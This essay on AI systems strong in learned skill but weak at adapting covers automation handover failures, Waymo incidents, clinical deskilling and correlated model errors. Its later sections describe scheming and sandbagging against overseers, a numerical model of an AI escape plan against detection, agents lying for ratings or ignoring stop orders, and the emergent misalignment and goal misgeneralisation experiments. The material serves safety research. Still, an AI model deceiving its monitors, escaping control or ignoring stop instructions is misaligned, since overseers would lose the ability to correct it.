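The standard example from aviation is Air France flight 447. On 1 June 2009, it was crossing the Atlantic on autopilot when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the two co-pilots in the cockpit had to fly by hand, at night and at high altitude. One of them raised the nose and mostly kept it up until the wings lost their lift. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

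France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found in its 2012 final report that neither co-pilot had been trained to fly by hand or deal with unreliable airspeed at high altitude. The stall warning also stopped when the measured speed became very low and started again when the pilot lowered the nose, which made the correct action seem to bring the danger back. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in the same way and flown on safely, so the accident is good evidence of how a handover can go wrong, but not of how often it does.

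Remote helpers have the further difficulty of joining a situation they haven't been following. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigators, describes a case in Austin on 12 January 2026, eight weeks after Waymo finished installing its school-bus fix. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus. It sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The car had been right to stop, but the worker wrongly answered "No", and this led it to drive past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

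Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, thinks regulators should set rules for how operators use remote help. Such rules seem sensible, particularly for the number of staff available in an emergency. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to give its ratio of remote workers to cars.

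### Whether doctors lose skill after using AI

Researchers have measured some skill loss in medicine. During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool's introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

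The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 percent of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 endoscopists were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

The study did not assign endoscopists at random to use AI, so something else may have changed between the two periods. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study did not report how long the endoscopists spent looking, which can strongly affect how much they find. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

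A Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before the period and 27.2 percent after it, not a significant difference. The seven less experienced endoscopists did better with AI but showed no significant gain or loss afterwards.

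Both results can be right. In Norway the tool did not help the experienced endoscopists find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, and may have kept the habit of waiting for a marker to appear. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. Skill loss within three months is therefore a reasonable worry but not an established fact. There is even less evidence on what happens over ten years, or to doctors who train with AI from the beginning.

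### Copies that fail together

If each of 1,000 human drivers independently has a 5 percent chance of freezing at a dark traffic light, about 50 will freeze, and almost never more than 80. If the drivers are instead 1,000 copies of one program, there may be a 5 percent chance that all of them freeze and a 95 percent chance that none does. The average is 50 in both cases, but traffic can get around 50 stopped cars far more easily than 1,000.

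Using several models gives limited protection against errors, because developers train them on similar text with similar methods. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On questions with four options, two models choosing at random among the wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company had more similar errors, as did larger and more accurate models, even those from different companies.

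Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a measure that adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They also found that models used as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves.

This matters to anyone who uses one model to check another. An error gets through when the checker makes the same mistake, and the chance of that is

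$$P(\text{missed}) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A) \times P(\text{same} \mid A, B)$$

where $A$ means that the first model is wrong, $B$ means that the checker is wrong, and "same" means that their wrong answers match. Suppose each model errs on 5 percent of questions with four options. If their errors were independent, the chance would be 0.05 × 0.05 × 1/3, or about 0.08 percent. Now suppose the checker is wrong on half of the questions that the first model gets wrong, and that they then agree 60 percent of the time. The chance becomes 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 1.5 percent, which is 18 times as high. The checker still catches 70 percent of the errors, so it is worth having, but a safety case that assumed independence would be badly wrong.

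The measured agreement may overstate the problem somewhat. Some test questions have a wrong answer in the key, so good models that answer them correctly are counted as making the same error. Multiple-choice tests also differ from real checking, in which the second model can look at the first one's reasoning. On the other hand, models with similar training probably share blind spots most often on unfamiliar cases, just as several leading Go programs were vulnerable to the same trick. A check that works in a different way, such as running the code or measuring the water depth with a sensor, is likely to be more useful than asking a third language model.

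### What incident records can and cannot show

A good incident record shows that a failure can happen and often explains how, as the school-bus filing does. Calculating a failure rate also requires the *exposure*, the number of occasions on which the failure could have happened. Austin's schools recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars. If the cars had met 19,000 stopped buses, the rate would be one in a thousand, which might be better than human drivers manage. If they had met 190, it would be one in ten, which would be alarming.

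Dividing the 1,593 long stops in the blackout by the 7,000 dark lights that the cars crossed would not give a reliable failure rate, because many of the stops may have had nothing to do with a light. Nor can a failure rate be calculated from reports of AI agents acting outside their instructions when nobody gives the number of tasks that the agents carried out.

Public databases usually contain even less. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Malfunction During San Francisco July 4th, Causing Traffic Disruption* (2026) is an entry, with an AI-written summary, in an international monitor of AI incidents. It describes cars that stalled or ran out of power in heavy holiday traffic, one that drove through exploding fireworks and another that caught fire. The summary does not include the number of cars on the road that night.

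Some failures are also much easier to notice than others. Cameras on school buses can record a robotaxi's mistakes, and passers-by film one that is stranded. Doctors can't report an adenoma they didn't see, so Budzyń and colleagues had to compare detection rates. If a skill-heavy system gave plausible but wrong advice in unusual cases, those failures might almost never appear in an incident database.

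Regulators can act without knowing how often failures occur. In *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, NHTSA describes a clear pattern of driverless vehicles entering emergency scenes or blocking ambulances and firefighters, and calls on developers to fix it immediately. In the letter itself, the agency rejects the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". They may be rare for one driver, but if a car meets one every 10,000 miles, Waymo's fleet would have met about 27,000 by June 2026.

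### Whether one fix can reach every copy

Developers have a strong reply to much of this, which is that a company can correct a whole fleet after one failure. When a person makes a mistake, usually only that person learns from it, and no group of human drivers could change its behaviour as quickly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the best example. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit, detected the water, slowed down and drove in. That same day Waymo restricted all 3,791 vehicles in its fleet from driving at times and places with a high risk of such floods.

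The restriction kept the cars away from the problem without making them better at handling it, and Waymo was still working on a final remedy in May. The recalled software dated back to March 2022, so the weakness may have existed for four years before this flood exposed it.

Fixes can also fail. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the school-bus update had worked, because most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the update was fully installed, though the immediate cause of at least one of these was the remote worker's wrong answer. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (2026) reports that Waymo has had no school-bus citations since March. How reassuring this is again depends on how many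 school buses the cars have encountered. If they have passed none illegally in 3,000 encounters, the true rate is probably below one in a thousand, but after only 30 encounters it could still be nearly one in ten.

An update can spread a fault through a fleet as efficiently as a fix. The August release introduced the school-bus problem in thousands of cars within weeks, whereas a driving instructor with a mistaken idea about buses would have misled only a few dozen pupils. Developers can reduce this risk by first installing each update on a small part of the fleet, though a trial during the summer holidays might miss a fault that appears only near school buses.

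Engineers who fix a system centrally also deal with unfamiliar situations one at a time. Suppose a system would handle 1,000 kinds of situation badly, each with a 10 percent chance of occurring in a given year, and engineers perfectly fix each kind after it first occurs. About 100 kinds will cause a failure in the first year. After seven years, about 480 will not yet have occurred, and about 48 of those will cause failures in the eighth year. The system gets steadily safer, but the engineers do the learning, and they can fix each kind only after it has caused a failure.

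Fixing a problem only after the first failure is tolerable when that failure is small, as most of those on the roads have been. A flooded road stopped one empty car, and the other 3,790 cars benefited from the fix. In the blackout, however, hundreds of cars were already in the affected area when the requests piled up, and the fix could only help in later blackouts.

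## Arguments about whether such a system would be easier to control

Waymo could restrict its whole fleet on the day of the flood because nothing in the cars resisted the change. An AI system that worked against its operators might use an early success to block later corrections, so the operators could not count on fixing it after the first failure. Nobody has built a purely skill-heavy system, so this has not been tested, and people who agree about what such a system could do still disagree about how hard it would be to control.

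### Why scheming might take flexible reasoning

Suppose a company suspects that its AI system is scheming. Staff regularly test the system for hidden skills it may have, researchers examine its network for signs of deception, specialised AI systems check its work, and engineers limit which computers it can reach. To go unnoticed, the system has to behave consistently towards all of them for months. If the company then adds a new kind of check, the system has to work out what would trigger that check without any training examples.

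A skill-heavy system would probably make a mistake if it tried to deceive its overseers. Even *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly on a test, takes judgement, because the system has to guess which tests matter and which mistakes a weaker system would make. Someone may read this reasoning if the system writes it down. Otherwise, the system has to do all of it in a single pass through its network, which leaves little room for a complicated plan.

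The writer who set out this argument in 2026 considers weak fluid ability very good news for safety while it lasts. But he or she puts the chance that slow progress in fluid ability will make AI arrive much later than the AI Futures Project's median forecasts at only about 20 percent. That estimate covers the speed of progress, not the likelihood that a skill-heavy system would stay under control.

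In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind make a similar case about *jagged* systems, whose strengths and weaknesses are much more uneven than people's. They suggest that a very jagged system may be unable to carry out a complex plan across several fields without people to fill its gaps, which arguably lowers the risk of losing control of it. But jaggedness could also raise the risk of accidents and misuse through what they call the "Golem Problem", in which a system has superhuman skill in a narrow area but lacks the common sense to use it safely.

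The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of a model's results, after converting each result into standard deviations above or below the human average. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 on a mathematics contest and −1.02 on ARC-AGI-1, which gives an index of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.29 and 0.47, for an index of 0.91. If unevenness does protect people, that protection shrank between the two models, at least on these two tests. However, a single score can't show which ability is missing, and some weaknesses, such as being bad at drawing, would not make a system easier to control.

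### What testers gain when the weights stay fixed

Developers can also argue that a system is safe because it lacks the skills to do a particular kind of harm. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, call this an *inability* safety case and base it on tests of dangerous capabilities. This argument suits a system that can't learn after the test. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that a system with continual learning might fail to understand something during testing and figure it out later.

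Such a system would also be easier to inspect. If 10,000 copies have identical weights that never change, researchers can spend six months examining one copy and apply what they find to the rest. Copies that keep learning from their own work soon become different from one another, so findings about one may not apply to the others, and may be out of date before the researchers finish.

Removing a dangerous skill should also work better on a skill-heavy system. A good chemist who forgot one synthesis might work it out again from first principles, but a system that depended on having learned the synthesis probably could not. But Shah and colleagues reported in 2025 that removing skills from a model, known as "unlearning", remained elusive and might damage useful abilities too much to be practical.

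These advantages are real but smaller than they look. Testing 1,000 skills one at a time takes 1,000 tests, but testing every pair takes 499,500, and a dangerous act might combine five skills. A safety case based on the system's inability to cause harm may also stop holding when someone builds a better harness, even though the model's weights have not changed.

Another problem with testing a model's behaviour is that the model may recognise the test. For *Measuring Alignment Eval Tells*, a note from the testing organisation METR, Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) had AI agents explore 36 tests of capability and 19 of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looks fake or a task looks like a trap. A model that can do this won't necessarily behave differently in the test.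 But a system that relies on accumulated skill should be good at recognising familiar kinds of test, so testers would probably learn more from kinds it has never seen.

### Drexler's proposal for bounded services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) bases a proposal for advanced AI on the separation of skill from learning. An expert who took a drug that blocked new long-term memories could still solve hard problems, and this separation is already routine in AI.

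Under Drexler's proposal, AI systems would provide *services*, which typically means delivering bounded results with bounded resources in a bounded time. For example, an engineering firm might order a bridge design to be delivered within two hours, using at most $50 of computing power. A design service that spent those two hours acquiring more servers would produce a worse design, and its developers would want to train that behaviour away. Such a service would be an exception to the assumption, made in many accounts of AI risk, that an AI system with almost any goal will benefit from gaining resources and avoiding shutdown.

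New skills would come from separate development services. If the firm started building tunnels, these services would gather data from many earlier jobs, train a component to design tunnels, test it and release it. The whole collection might adapt quite well even if no component could learn anything. Drexler therefore proposes a system that is not skill-heavy overall, although its parts are. Control of the system depends largely on who directs the development services.

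The industry has followed only some of this. Companies usually freeze a model's weights before release, but they also build general agents that keep notes and work towards an open-ended goal for weeks, like the one that ran Anthropic's shop. Drexler expected fully general, self-improving agents to offer no compelling advantage over services. Today's agents are well short of that, but their spread suggests that people value not having to divide a job into bounded tasks themselves.

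Drexler also lists risks that services would not remove. Services could help people build dangerous agents or give criminals new abilities, and researchers still need to study when a collection of services might start to behave like an agent. An organisation that orders thousands of two-hour design jobs could have good reason to seek power, even if doing so would make no sense as part of any single job.

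### Learned responses and search at run time

Another reason for optimism comes from how a system chooses what to do. Beren Millidge, in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, distinguishes systems that search for the best action when they meet a situation from systems that apply a response they have already learned. In simplified notation, the first kind, *direct* optimisation, computes

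$$a^*(x) = \arg\max_{a} R(x, a)$$

where $x$ is the situation, $a$ is a possible action and $R$ is a score for how good the action is. A chess program does this when it looks ahead through possible moves.

In *amortised* optimisation, most of the work happens in advance. Developers collect $n$ situations $x_i$ with good actions $a_i$, and training finds the network weights $\phi$ that give the smallest total error $L$:

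$$\phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_{\phi}(x_i), a_i\big)$$

In a new situation, the system simply gives the network's answer, $f_{\phi^*}(x)$. Developers pay for training once and spread its high cost over many cheap answers.

The first formula does not include past behaviour, so with enough computing power the search may find an action unlike anything the system has done before. If $R$ leaves out something people care about, that action could be terrible. The second kind of system depends on how its network generalises from examples, and Millidge expects it to behave fairly similarly to how it did before. Developers can influence it by choosing the examples as well as the score. Millidge also thinks such systems are less likely to gain new abilities suddenly from a little data, and so are likely to be much safer overall.

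A skill-heavy system would mostly stay close to its training examples, which is reassuring only if those examples are safe. A commenter on Millidge's essay argues that if the training data contain the harmful solutions that a search would have found, the network will learn them too. Removing all of them from the data might then be as hard as preventing a search from finding them.

Most capable systems also combine the two methods, as AlphaGo did. People likewise act largely on habit but can plan when a problem is new and important. Millidge was very uncertain but thought AGI would most likely be a mixture of the two, mostly amortised. A language model already does a basic kind of planning when it reasons step by step in writing. Training could also produce a search inside the network, if searching is the best way to get the right answers. Millidge thought a single pass was too short for a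 powerful search, but that a model able to read its own earlier notes would have more room for one.

Other people can also add a search from outside the model, as the designers of the Schema harness did for unfamiliar games. Someone who had inspected only the weights and concluded that the model acts from habit would have been right, but that conclusion would not have held for the model and harness together.

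### Habits of deception, and good habits that fail

A system that is weak at learning on new problems could still deceive people in ways it learned during training. Its training text describes many frauds and undercover operations, and training with rewards can teach it other deceptions. Suppose a company trains a customer-service agent on customers' ratings. Customers give higher ratings when they hear that their refund is on its way, so the agent may learn to tell them this whether or not it is true. It could then deceive thousands of people a day without any plan. Shah and colleagues define misalignment broadly enough to include an "instinctive" bias that a model has learned.

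This sort of habit is probably easier to catch than a plan, because the agent tells the same lie in the same circumstances and staff can compare its messages with the payment records. Catching the habit gets harder if the company penalises every lie that a reviewer notices, because the penalties may teach the agent which lies reviewers tend to miss, though they may teach it to be honest.

Exploration can be a learned skill too. A system trained in thousands of different environments might learn to try each control once, record what changed, and test a guess before relying on it. These habits would help it in new environments, though nobody knows how much. This kind of training may partly explain why scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1 percent to 100 percent within eight months.

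Good behaviour is also learned, and like any other skill it may fail under distribution shift. Suppose developers train a purchasing agent to stop whenever a manager writes "stop". The company later replaces these messages with a status field in a database, and the agent keeps buying because it never learned that the field means the same thing. Somebody will soon notice if the change also ruins the agent's purchasing, but if only the stopping fails, the company has an agent that buys competently while ignoring instructions to stop.

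The second outcome is more worrying, and it seems unwise to assume it is rare. An agent might make a million purchases in training and receive only a few thousand orders to stop, so its skill at purchasing could easily be more robust than its tendency to stop when told. Researchers can't determine how often this happens by argument alone. They need to run experiments on trained models, including measurements of whether the models pursue reward or just become incoherent.

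A system might also escape control without doing much that is new to it. One with a lot of practice at hacking might break into other computers using only familiar kinds of flaw. Another might persuade an employee to give it access, using arguments that have worked on thousands of people. Weak adaptation would not protect anyone in these cases. Morris, Altman and colleagues doubt that a single narrow skill is usually enough for a catastrophe, since complex attacks combine reasoning, programming and knowledge of the target.

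Defenders can also make the situation less familiar by changing their procedures often and using software whose code isn't public. This should hinder a skill-heavy system more than one that adapts well, but it also burdens the staff, who have to learn the new procedures.

### A plan with four unfamiliar steps

A small calculation shows how much a few unfamiliar steps could matter. Suppose a plan to escape control has 20 steps, all of which must succeed. The system has practised 16 of them and succeeds at each one 99 percent of the time. The other four are new, and it succeeds at each of those half the time. The chance that the whole plan works is

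$$p = 0.99^{16} \times 0.5^{4} \approx 0.85 \times 0.0625 \approx 0.053$$

or about 5 percent. If all 20 steps were familiar, it would be 82 percent, so weak adaptation looks like good protection against a single attempt.

But a company may run thousands of copies of a model at once. If each attempt has a 5.3 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts works is $1 - 0.947^{100}$, which is over 99 percent.

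This assumes that nobody reacts to the failures, of which there would be about 95. Suppose instead that staff notice each failed attempt with probability $d$, and that they shut down every copy as soon as they notice one. If the system would otherwise keep trying, its chance of succeeding before the shutdown is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,d}$$

The series of attempts ends with either a success, which has probability $p$ on each attempt, or a failure that staff notice, which has probability $(1-p)\,d$. The formula gives the probability that the series ends with a success. The table compares the system above with one that adapts better, succeeding at each new step 90 percent of the time and so having a 56 percent chance of success on a single attempt. Each system makes at most 100 attempts.

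| Chance that staff notice a failed attempt (percent) | Skill-heavy system succeeds (percent) | Better-adapting system succeeds (percent) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | over 99 | over 99 |
| 1 | 85 | 99 |
| 10 | 36 | 93 |
| 50 | 10 | 72 |
| 90 | 6 | 58 |

With no detection, the two systems are equally dangerous. When staff notice half of the failures, the skill-heavy system succeeds 10 percent of the time and the other succeeds 72 percent. But detection helps only if people act on what they notice. If an overworked team treats each failure as a glitch and restarts the session, the result is the same as with no detection (the top row of the table).

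The figure of over 99 percent also depends heavily on the attempts being independent, but copies of one model share blind spots. Suppose that each new step is either one the system can always do or one it can never do, with even odds. The chance that it can do all four is then 1 in 16, or about 6 percent. Making 100 attempts doesn't raise that chance, even if nobody is watching, because a system that fails the first time will fail every time. A skill-heavy system that repeats its mistakes, as KataGo did, may be closer to this case, although random variation in a model's answers would make its attempts differ somewhat.

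Practice, however, improves the system's odds. If it can try each new step up to five times without anyone noticing and without restarting the plan, its chance of getting past that step is 97 percent, and its chance of completing the plan is 75 percent. All the percentages here are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. The same system could be fairly safe or very dangerous, depending on how similar its copies' mistakes are and how quickly people respond to the first few.

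### When a better way of learning arrives

The system's developers would have strong commercial reasons to fix its weakness at learning. If they succeeded, the new system might improve very quickly because of an *overhang*, meaning unused computing power, data or skill that a new learning method could exploit at once.

Suppose a company's data centre takes 90 days to train a skill-heavy model, and someone discovers a method that gets the same result with a thousandth of the computation. The company could train an equally capable system in about two hours, or use the full 90 days to train one with a thousand times the computation needed to match the old model. The new system might also learn from the old one's output or use it as a tool. A long period of skill-heavy AI could therefore make the eventual jump in capability larger, since companies would spend that period building data centres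 and collecting expert knowledge.

Byrnes holds an especially extreme version of this view, in which language models never reach superintelligence but a method closer to human learning eventually does. The main evidence is the human brain, a single design that fits in a fairly small genome. People used it to invent farming, science and computers, though it didn't evolve for any of them. Byrnes guesses that a human-level system of this kind could train and run on roughly one gaming graphics card. After the method's first impressive results, reaching superintelligence might take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research, and the method might go from seeming irrelevant to producing superintelligence in two years at most.

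Safety methods designed for language models might not work on a brain-like learner. Today's models learn mostly from human text and often reason in words people can read, and a brain-like learner might do neither. Byrnes also expects it to be much more prone to scheming than today's models. If tens of thousands of groups could afford to train one, as Byrnes predicts, rules for large data centres would not cover most of them. Theft would also be easier, because the most valuable secret would be an idea rather than an enormous file of weights.

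Byrnes expected language models to remain ordinary research aids, comparable to search engines, and not to become autonomous researchers. This part of the forecast now looks wrong, since a system built on a language model proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in 2026. Language models now seem more likely to help find a better learning method, which could bring the transition forward. Byrnes had considered that possibility and replied that the dangerous period would still begin after the discovery, whether a person or an AI made it.

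### Whether the change would be gradual

Shah and colleagues base their safety plan on the opposite assumption, *approximate continuity*. They expect no large jumps in general ability as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow fairly gradually. Developers could then test their safety methods on each generation of systems and fix flaws in those methods before the next. They accept that a single step from the chatbots of 2025 to a system that made all human work obsolete would very likely cause some major problem that nobody had foreseen.

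There are decent reasons to expect gradual progress even when the learning method changes. New technologies usually work badly at first, and continual learning seems to fit this pattern, since models still forget a lot when developers update them. Laboratories with a lot of computing power will probably get a new method working expensively before anyone gets it working on a single graphics card. Investors have also put enormous sums into AI systems that still fall short of people in important ways, which fits a gradual path somewhat better than a sudden one. One researcher who finds these reasons persuasive still sees about a 10 percent chance that a sudden advance will bring at least two years' worth of progress before AI can fully automate AI research.

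Gradual progress need not be steady. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, driven by reasoning models. It fitted several kinds of curve to past results and compared how well each predicted results left out of the fitting. Reasoning models came from a new way of training and using models, so a change of method did affect the pace of progress. But these models improved steadily over more than a year, and safety researchers could study the early ones before the later ones existed. A change of method on that scale would be much easier to manage than the one Byrnes describes.

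Even so, approximate continuity does not limit how fast progress happens in calendar time, as Shah and colleagues stress. Suppose developers test their safety methods each time the inputs double, and repairing a fault takes two months. If a doubling takes six months, they have four months to spare. If AI systems speed up the research so that a doubling takes three weeks, the inputs will double almost three more times before the repair is ready. The developers could wait for the repair, but only by withholding a better system from their own researchers for two months while their competitors carried on.

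## Experiments on goals, errors and control in trained models

An AI agent that fails in an unfamiliar situation may be confused, or it may be competently pursuing a goal that nobody intended. For example, a confused delivery robot might drive into a wall and stop, while one with the wrong destination would avoid every wall on its way there. The argument that a skill-heavy system would be easier to control depends on its failures coming mostly from confusion. Experiments on trained models partly support that assumption but also give good reasons to doubt it.

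### The agent that ran past the coin

In the simple video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on randomly generated levels and rewarded it only for getting the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and jumped the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

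This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its developers rewarded. The reward in CoinRun was correct, but nothing in training distinguished "get the coin" from "go right", and going right was apparently easier to learn.

To distinguish this from confusion, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path $\tau$ that an agent takes. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little of the intended reward and, on average,

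$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

Here $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ is the probability of the path if the agent is pursuing some goal, averaged over the possible goals, and $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ is its probability if the agent is following a mechanical rule without a goal. Suppose a mouse in a maze comes to 20 junctions, each with two exits, and always takes the exit that leads towards the top right corner. If a mouse heading for that corner turns correctly 95 percent of the time, the path has probability $0.95^{20}$, or about 0.36. For a mouse that turns at random, the probability is about one in a million. Even someone who had thought the goal a thousand times less likely than random turning should now think it much more likely.

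The researchers did train such a mouse, with the cheese always in the top right corner, and it kept heading for that corner after they moved the cheese. In another game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so picking up every key helped the agent earn rewards. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agent routinely collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys had no use.

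It isn't always clear which goal is wrong. After training a simulated mouse to reach a yellow line, researchers offered it a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89 percent of the time. Its training didn't show whether colour or shape mattered, so choosing the gem was a mistake only if the developers intended it to choose the line.

A success rate alone can hide the problem. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of the altered levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent, because an agent crossing the level often hits the coin by accident. The small difference could come from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

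In these games, placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that trained with coins scattered over only the last fifth of the level and could then find them anywhere. The amount of training may also matter. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), the cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of the training mazes and could be anywhere in the others. The agent first learned to drift up and left. It then learned to head for the corner, picking up the cheese if it lay on the way. Only later did it learn to go directly to the cheese, so a developer who stopped training too early would have had a competent agent with the wrong goal.

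These experiments used tiny networks in toy games, but they give some experimental support to the worry that a purchasing agent could buy competently while ignoring orders to stop. In unfamiliar levels, the CoinRun agent kept its skills but pursued the wrong goal. Weak generalisation therefore protects people only when new situations also disrupt the skills a system would need to do harm.

Langosco and colleagues note that an agent without varied training tends to memorise sequences of actions, which stop working when conditions change. They consider this less dangerous than a failure in which the agent keeps its skills, because a capable agent can use those skills to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes, while an incompetent one can only cause accidents. An accident at a chemical plant can still be very bad, but the system would not be working against the people trying to contain it.

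### Splitting errors into consistent and random parts

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much of a language model's error comes from each kind of failure. They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

*Bias* is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and *variance* is how much its answers scatter around their own average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from scatter. Over a set of questions $q_i$, it is

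$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}(q_i)}{\sum_i \text{error}(q_i)}$$

Suppose a purchasing agent should order 100 crates of fruit, and in three runs of the same task it orders 100, 120 and 140. The average is 120, so the bias is 20 and its square is 400. The orders differ from their average by 20, 0 and 20, which gives a variance of 800 / 3, or about 267. The total error is about 667, and the error-incoherence is 0.4. An agent that ordered 120 crates every time would have an error-incoherence of 0, and one that ordered 80, 100 and 120 would have an error-incoherence of 1. (For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version of the formula for probabilities. Two other versions gave similar results.)

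In this scheme, an agent that consistently pursues the wrong goal has high bias, and a confused one has high variance. The researchers took at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included science questions, repairs to real software and questions about AI safety.

The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from scatter (error-incoherence). This is partly because models reason longer on harder questions. To allow for difficulty, the researchers split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer one. Instructing models to reason for longer, however, slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. So the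 warning sign seems to be a model spending longer than usual on a problem without being asked to, perhaps because it keeps changing its approach.

Larger Qwen3 models, of up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors on every group of questions. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions but more random on the hardest ones, though this second trend was less clear. The researchers also trained small networks from scratch to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks got larger, their bias shrank much faster than their variance, meaning that they improved faster at aiming for the right point than at moving towards it reliably.

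Hägele and colleagues expect a future in which AI systems sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. For a system with vast skill but weak learning, this would be fairly good news, since escaping control would require carrying out a long, hard plan.

### How much the "hot mess" result shows

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance rather than bias, so it can rise while the model becomes more reliable. For example, if squared bias falls from 100 to 10 and variance falls from 100 to 30, error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.75 even though both kinds of error have shrunk.

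The researchers acknowledge that nearly all the tasks also had a known right answer that the models' training had rewarded fairly accurately. They worry that if developers reward the wrong thing, consistent error would come to dominate as models improve, because a more capable model gets closer to whatever its training rewards. Their results therefore mainly concern how well a model achieves a goal that developers have specified correctly.

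Another difficulty is that varied actions can serve a single goal. A burglar who tries a different window every night is still consistently trying to break in. For the open-ended safety questions, the researchers measured variation by converting each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. On that measure, a model that gave ten different arguments for the same dangerous conclusion could look less coherent than one that repeated a single argument.

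Random errors are also the easiest kind to remove. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, so averaging ten orders would cut the purchasing agent's variance from 267 to about 27. Its bias would stay at 20 however many orders it averaged. An agent often can't average actions it takes in the world, such as sending an email. But where it can practise privately or check its work, a confused agent may become effective without any change to its weights.

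The study used models from 2025 and tested them more on hard tasks than on unfamiliar ones. It is decent evidence that confusion is a common way for language models to fail on long tasks, but much weaker evidence that they will not learn bad goals.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a model's habits can spread far beyond the settings where it learned them, so developers of a skill-heavy system can't be confident about its behavior elsewhere after checking only those settings. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a programming request with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaw. When they then asked questions unrelated to programming, the model sometimes praised the idea of AI ruling over people or gave dangerous advice. It gave answers like these about 20 percent of the time on a small set of selected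 questions, while the original model never did. They called this *emergent misalignment*.

In a control experiment, the training data contained the same insecure code, but the users said they needed it for a computer security class, and the effect almost disappeared. The model must therefore have learned more than a programming habit in the original experiment. One plausible explanation is that an assistant that secretly provides unsafe code resembles a malicious character, and training on it made the model more like such a character in general.

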